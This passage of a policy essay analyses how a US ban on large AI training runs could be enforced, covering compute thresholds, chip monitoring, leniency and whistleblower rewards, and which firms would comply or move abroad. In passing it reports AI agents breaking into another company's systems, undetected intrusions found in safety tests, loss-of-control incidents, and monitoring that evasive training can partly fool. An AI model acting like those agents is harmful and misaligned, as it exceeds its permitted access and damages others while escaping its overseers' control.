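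Bigger data centres also shorten the time available to detect a training run. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for two more years, the largest site could perform 10^27 operations in about two days instead of 20.

#### Abilities that come after the main run

A threshold on training also works less well when a model gains abilities after its original training run. Developers can train it further on particular tasks, or let it "reason" for longer before it answers, which uses computing power but involves no training. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count such work, which is also harder to notice because it can be much smaller than the original run.

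Thomson is a 2026 model whose report describes it as continual learning of frontier models. Its developers counted about 4.6 × 10^23 operations for the larger version. They used 88,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $320,000 at the rental price above. Nothing suggests that the model is dangerous, but a project of that size would not be found from the air, and it is less than a twentieth of the Sanders–Casar limit.

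Barnett points out that if longer reasoning takes a lot of hardware, only large clusters could do it, which may make it easier to monitor. The worst case for enforcement is a model that can automate AI research, because it could make further training more efficient while running on chips that no threshold covers. Limits on what human researchers do would then achieve much less.

Training spread over many sites would weaken any system that watches individual data centres. One response Barnett mentions is to ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but that would affect many people who have nothing to do with AI.

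Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies for any of these changes. He concludes that governments should act early, which is reasonable if starting late would do far more harm than starting unnecessarily. Someone who doubts this could fairly reply that the same uncertainty would justify controls at almost any time. His plan is for governments that want a high level of assurance, and he accepts that monitoring every run may not suit a system that relies on legal liability or companies' own reports.

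### What closer monitoring would cost

The least expensive proposals regulate chips rather than people. Governments could require new chips to confirm their location, and keep the supply chain concentrated by restricting exports of chip-making equipment. Barnett also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent instead. That would keep hardware in a few places that inspectors can visit, but universities and start-ups would then depend on companies such as Google and Microsoft, which develop AI themselves and would hold detailed records of their competitors' work. Heim and colleagues recognise that oversight by cloud providers raises questions about competition and could make foreign customers, including governments, reluctant to use American services.

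How far monitoring intrudes on customers' privacy depends on how detailed it is. Bills and power readings reveal little about a customer's work. Showing which model a customer trained, or on what data, currently requires access to confidential code and files. A hospital that analyses patient records has good reason to object to that. Chips that can prove what they ran without revealing the rest may eventually help, but the technique needs more development. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier meant to give regulators a less invasive option. Kimpson and colleagues cite a test in which readings taken from the chips once a second identified training with 98.2% accuracy, though accuracy dropped considerably when the operator tried to disguise the training.

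A lower threshold affects more people. The lowest-threshold proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require monitoring any cluster equivalent to at least 16 H100s. Renting that many costs about $400,000 a year, which many university departments and small companies can afford. A rule that applied only to clusters capable of 10^27 operations in a few months would affect a handful of owners, nearly all of whom already deal with regulators.

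If monitoring proved unreliable, governments could still order operators to switch chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Barnett treats this as a last resort because the same chips serve lawful users of existing models. He also thinks a halt of more than a few months would require restrictions on research that makes training more efficient, perhaps with regular interviews of the researchers. Those restrictions would keep the threshold effective for longer, but they would apply to people who had never used more than a few chips and would cover ideas that might equally make lawful AI cheaper.

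## Who would obey, who would leave and who would ignore the ban

The size of a training run mostly determines how easily the authorities can see it and trace it to somebody. The other four features identified in the earlier crimes depend on who is behind the run. The table applies them to an American ban.

| Possible offender | Within reach | Few and hard to replace | Lawful assets to lose | Dependent on a chokepoint | Most similar earlier case |
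|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American AI companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binance and OKX today |
| Their executives and researchers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | The exchanges' founders |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nvidia and the Thai orders |
| Companies that move abroad | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Binance in its early years |
| Foreign companies | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Chinese buyers of smuggled chips |
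| Governments' own programmes | No | Yes | No | Partly | None |
| Small groups using published models | Partly | No | Partly | No | Booter operators |

### Large AI companies

Only five to ten American firms develop frontier AI, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). An unlicensed training run could give one of them a lead worth many billions of dollars. But the firm would risk all its existing products and its data centres, which can cost more than $10 billion each. Google's and Meta's shareholders would want to know about that risk, and loan agreements commonly let lenders demand early repayment from a borrower that breaks the law.

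There is some evidence from 2026 that these companies comply when the law costs them money. Access to two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June because of US export restrictions and resumed on 1 July, the day after the government lifted them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). However, Anthropic could hardly have ignored the restrictions in secret, because everyone can see whether a product is on sale. A training run would be a harder test because it is easier to hide.

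Several companies also said in September that they wanted to go more slowly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access to the company's systems. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match that promise. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar promise. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and shelved a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

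If a ban stopped every company, one that sincerely wants to slow down but fears falling behind its competitors would lose little. Slowing down because a statute requires it is also legally much safer for companies than agreeing to do so among themselves. Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law.

But promises are easy to make, and OpenAI's pause was over by 1 October. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that month and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

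Anthropic's lobbying is a better guide to what kind of law it would accept. In October it confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only a federal judge in Washington, D.C. could order the suspension, at the Commerce Department's request. The draft would override some state laws on AI risk, and The News International mentions no requirement to get permission before training. Anthropic called these policies sensible. They are far weaker than the Sanders–Casar bill, so a company that supports slowing down may still fight a licensing law.

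If such a law passed, the large companies would probably obey its wording and try to stay just under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a compute threshold leaves open, such as whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data, runs that fail halfway and have to restart, or experiments that add nothing to the final model. They report estimates that work after the initial training takes up 10% to 20% of total computation. A developer who used 9 × 10^24 operations for the initial training and a fifth of the total afterwards would reach about 1.1 × 10^25. That would exceed the Sanders–Casar limit only if the later work counts.

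Some people would rather regulate any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. Companies would find it harder to avoid that rule by relabelling part of a training run, but lawmakers would still have to specify what those companies may not do.

Binance and OKX broke the law while they were growing and pleaded guilty once they had a great deal to lose. The leading AI companies are already at that later stage. A start-up with one big idea and no other business is more like the young Binance, and its founders are much more likely than Google's executives to think they have nothing to lose.

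### Executives and researchers

An executive with a large shareholding could make a fortune from an unlicensed run. Most researchers would gain much less, and they could earn nearly as much doing lawful work for another employer. In Becker's model, good lawful alternatives and high earnings both make prison a stronger threat, so researchers should be among the easiest people to deter. A project could replace one researcher, but it probably couldn't continue after losing dozens.

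For executives, much depends on whether prosecutors charge individuals. They charged Binance's founder, but in OKX's case they charged only the company. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, cites Supreme Court decisions from 1943 and 1975 that upheld convictions of senior officers for their employees' violations, even if the officers neither took part in the violations nor knew about them. An officer could escape conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation. Congress could write a similar duty into a training ban, but Slabe notes that the Court has mostly limited crimes that don't require a guilty state of mind to those with modest penalties. A 20-year sentence would almost certainly require proof of at least recklessness.

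Some people would ignore the ban because they think the work is too important to stop. They would still need colleagues, any of whom might disclose it.

### How many people can keep a secret

Suppose that everyone who knows a training run is illegal has the same small chance of reporting it before it ends, and that each person decides independently. The figures below are invented.

| People who know | Chance of exposure if each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 3% chance |
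|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
| 200 | 87% | 99.8% |

Real colleagues don't decide independently, because they share beliefs and a company can pick loyal people for a secret project. It can also let most of them assume a licence exists. A public register of licensed runs would make that harder, because any employee could check it.

#### What happened when price-fixers could confess

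The best evidence on rewarding confessions comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has guaranteed full amnesty to the first member that reports a cartel not yet under investigation. A programme for individual informers followed in 1994. Sauvagnat (2010), in *Prosecution and Leniency Programs*, cites a vitamin cartel that collapsed in 1999 after Rhône-Poulenc cooperated. Rhône-Poulenc paid no American fine, while fellow members Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF paid $500 million and $225 million.

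Researchers can't count hidden cartels, so they have to infer the effect of leniency from the ones that are discovered. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modelled how cartels form and end, and applied the model to every American cartel indictment and similar charge from 1985 to 2005. If a reform makes detection more likely, discoveries should rise at first, as existing cartels are exposed, and then fall as fewer new ones form. The pattern around the 1993 leniency reform was consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

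A later fall in discoveries could also mean that cartels had learned to hide better. Borrell, García and colleagues (2019), in *25 Years of Leniency Programs*, think this unlikely, partly because cartels formed after leniency began in the EU and Spain didn't last as long as earlier ones. They also found that 60 of 89 EU cases began with an application for leniency. But their data also include only discovered cartels.

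The design of a leniency programme seems to matter. Brenner, as described by Sauvagnat, found no clear deterrent effect from the EU's first leniency policy of 1996, which did not guarantee full amnesty to the first informer and was revised in 2002. Harrington and Chang (2012), in *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program*, show in a model that leniency can increase the number of cartels if penalties are low and confessions take up so much staff time that other investigations suffer. Confessions would probably not overwhelm an AI regulator, because there are so few possible offenders.

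Laboratory experiments suggest why leniency works. For *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2009), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had pairs of participants in Stockholm and Rome act as competing firms that could secretly agree on prices. Leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that survived. When informers also received a reward from the other firm's fine, participants systematically reported their cartels and prices fell close to the competitive level.

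*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011) describes a second, more surprising experiment, in which the first cartel member to report got immunity. A high fine then deterred cartels strongly even when the authorities had no chance of finding them on their own, although most research on crime finds that severity matters little when detection is unlikely. Participants still risked being reported by a partner, and a bigger fine gave each of them more reason to worry about being second. If the result carries over to AI, a long sentence could deter much more when it comes with immunity for the first to confess.

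A cartel needs several companies, each of which can report the others, but a single company can carry out an unlicensed training run. Amnesty for companies would therefore achieve little. It would have to be offered to individual employees, and perhaps to the cloud provider or an investor.

#### Rewards and protection for informers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% were insiders and at least 87% seemed to have moral reasons. Money played a part in 27% of cases, although rewards were rarely available. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI informers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, according to *Verifying International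 Agreements on AI* (2025).

These cases can't show how many more people would have come forward for money, because the sample contains no one who stayed silent. About two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is quick for a three-year fraud but may be too late for a 90-day training run. Half of them went to their own organisation first, which in an illegal AI project would warn the people running it.

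A percentage of the fine may also be the wrong reward. If an informer stops a start-up's training run in the second week, the company may have nothing left to pay. A fixed sum from public funds would be more reliable, but it would have to be large. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. When the British competition authority introduced rewards in 2008, the maximum was £100,000.

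Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*), and most state laws protect only people who report a violation of law. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects warnings about a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nothing illegal has happened. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

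A criminal ban would itself close part of the gap. Huge training runs are usually lawful today, but under a ban an employee who reported one would be reporting a crime, which existing state laws are more likely to cover.

### Chip and cloud suppliers

A supplier gains only the price of its chips or the rent, which is about $11 million for a run of 10^25 operations on B200s. A large cloud company would be foolish to risk its access to new chips for that amount. Nvidia and Super Micro reported suspicious orders worth far more. Large suppliers would therefore probably obey, provided the law made clear when to ask for a licence.

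Small resellers have less to lose, and some would risk supplying an unlicensed developer. A cloud company that has invested billions in the developer it supplies would be harder to deter, because it would also share in the developer's profits. Regulators shouldn't rely on such a company as their only witness.

### Companies that could move abroad

A developer can move a partly trained model abroad on a hard drive or over a fast connection. The hardware is much slower and more expensive to move, and exporting the best chips to many countries requires a licence. An established company would also have to leave behind customers, staff and contracts, so it would be more likely to lobby for a weaker law than to move.

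A start-up planning a run of 10^25 operations could move it abroad with only rented chips and a few people willing to live there. This might not break the ban, because American courts generally presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress says otherwise. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to extend the ban to Americans who train abroad. Even if they did, prosecutors would need the host country's cooperation.

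In its early years, Binance stayed offshore but kept serving Americans, which gave American prosecutors grounds to charge it. An offshore AI company that wants American customers would be in the same position, particularly if the law also banned the sale of models trained without a licence. A company that sells elsewhere, or uses its model only internally, would face much less risk of prosecution. New companies would probably be the first to relocate, and more would follow if the ban lasted for years.

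### Foreign rivals and the case for an agreement

A company in China has no reason to fear an American prison sentence unless its staff travel abroad. It would gain whatever lead American companies gave up. Its main weakness is its need for foreign chips, but smugglers have supplied perhaps a third of China's AI computing power. Foreign companies would mostly ignore the ban and respond to export controls.

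Many critics think a national ban would be self-defeating. Daniel Castro, president of the Washington think tank ITIF, said of the Sanders–Casar bill that China would not stop developing advanced AI because the United States did. In his view, the ban would give China a strategic advantage and do nothing to remove the underlying risks.

Supporters can answer that a lead in building something nobody can control isn't worth having. That is a good reply if the danger is loss of control, but a poor one if the danger is a hostile government getting a powerful system that obeys it. They can also say that an American halt would slow rivals who copy American methods, though it would hardly stop them. Castro's objection seems strong against a permanent ban by one country, but weaker against a short pause or a law that takes full effect only when other countries adopt the same limit.

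An international agreement would also leave fewer places to move to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts one. Members would monitor each other with their own intelligence sources, such as satellites, and promise not to hide things from that monitoring. Credible information about dangerous activity could lead to an inspection of a suspected site. People who reported concealed chips, undeclared data centres or prohibited training would get protection and assistance, and a country that mistreated them would violate the agreement.

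China's published position leaves some room for talks but is far from endorsing a limit on training. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that AI should always remain under human control and opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, which is how Beijing describes American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Neither proposal included a limit on training. China might well ask for looser chip controls in return for accepting one, which would weaken what is now the main constraint on its developers.

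### Governments' own programmes

A domestic ban would not stop a government's own project, because the government could license or exempt it. Scientists working for a foreign government would be even safer from prosecution, since their state would both employ and protect them. Governments could gain militarily as well as commercially from such projects. None of the five earlier crimes is a close match. Even in the ransomware case, Russia pretended to treat the groups as criminals.

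*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that world leaders could declare secret frontier development a serious offence, even for people acting on a superior's orders, and guarantee asylum to informers and their families. Asylum seems more useful than a cash reward, because a scientist who fears the secret police won't inform for money. Even so, research needs relatively few chips and leaves less physical evidence than most weapons programmes did. If anything deterred governments, it would be what other governments might do to them.

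### Small groups using published models

A small group can download a published model and train it further for thousands of dollars. Its members might want a useful tool, a reputation or just to see if it works. They have jobs and savings to lose, but there are many such groups and each needs few chips, so stopping one would achieve as little as closing one booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks.

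Most of this work would fall far below 10^25 operations and stay legal, unless the resulting model had one of the bill's "precursor" traits. A limit on operations may also miss important small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below a threshold of 10^26 operations.

Clear warnings might deter people who don't know the law, as adverts seem to have deterred young customers of booter (DDoS-for-hire) services. The few who wanted to go ahead anyway would be very hard to stop. Lawmakers would do better to control the publication of dangerous models, since only a few companies can make the original models.

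### A prize that seems to cancel the punishment

Some founders may believe that the first company to build a superintelligent system would become too rich or powerful for any court to punish. In the earlier formula, the expected penalty is pF. If these founders think they have an 80% chance of succeeding, and that success would put them beyond punishment, their expected penalty falls to a fifth of pF. The gain they expect is almost unlimited, so doubling the sentence would not deter them.

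Criminal penalties would not deter the handful of founders who believe they will own the future if they succeed, but stopping their training runs would still work, because they get that reward only if they finish. Penalties would deter most of the hundreds of ordinary people and firms those founders need. An engineer expects a salary and a bank expects interest, so they would risk the same prison term or loss of a licence for a much smaller reward.

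### Whether the threat of prison would hide accidents

Much of what the public knows about AI accidents comes from the companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed. Slabe cites a legal analysis that concluded the new state AI laws arguably didn't require anyone to report the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and didn't sue.

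The Sanders–Casar bill could discourage such disclosures as well as safety tests. The bill counts hacking into computers as a precursor trait, so a company that published an honest account of an incident like this would provide evidence that it possessed a banned system. Its lawyers would presumably tell it to publish nothing. This is perhaps the strongest practical objection to prison terms for traits that appear by accident.

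Voluntary disclosure also has limits. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Lawmakers could require companies to report accidents and promise not to use a prompt report to prosecute the company for the accident it describes. Concealing an accident or deliberately starting an unlicensed run would remain a crime. American aviation has a similar scheme, under which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

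Slabe proposes another way to reward care, which is to make it an offence for a company's AI system to cause serious harm unless the company can prove that it took reasonable precautions. Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud works like this. The proposed offence would give companies a reason to keep good safety records instead of destroying them, but it would apply only after the harm, so it couldn't replace a limit on training.

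### Firms the government may not want to prosecute

A government that uses a company's models for defence or cybersecurity may be reluctant to charge it, let alone dissolve it. In September 2026 President Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Ten days later he signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies know that his administration would probably not shut any of them down.

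Large firms do get prosecuted. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 over failing to maintain adequate controls against money laundering, but it stayed in business, as Binance did. These cases suggest that an AI company would probably face a fine and a monitor, and that the government wouldn't carry out a threat to impose a "corporate death penalty". The government could more believably threaten to delete an illegal model, bar the executives responsible or suspend the company's training for a year, because it could do these things without losing its supplier.

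States could act if federal prosecutors did not. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection law, and Florida has tried to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. States have less reason than the federal government to protect a defence supplier. But Congress would have to leave them the power to act, and Anthropic's draft would bar any department, agency or officer from suspending a model without going through the judge in Washington.
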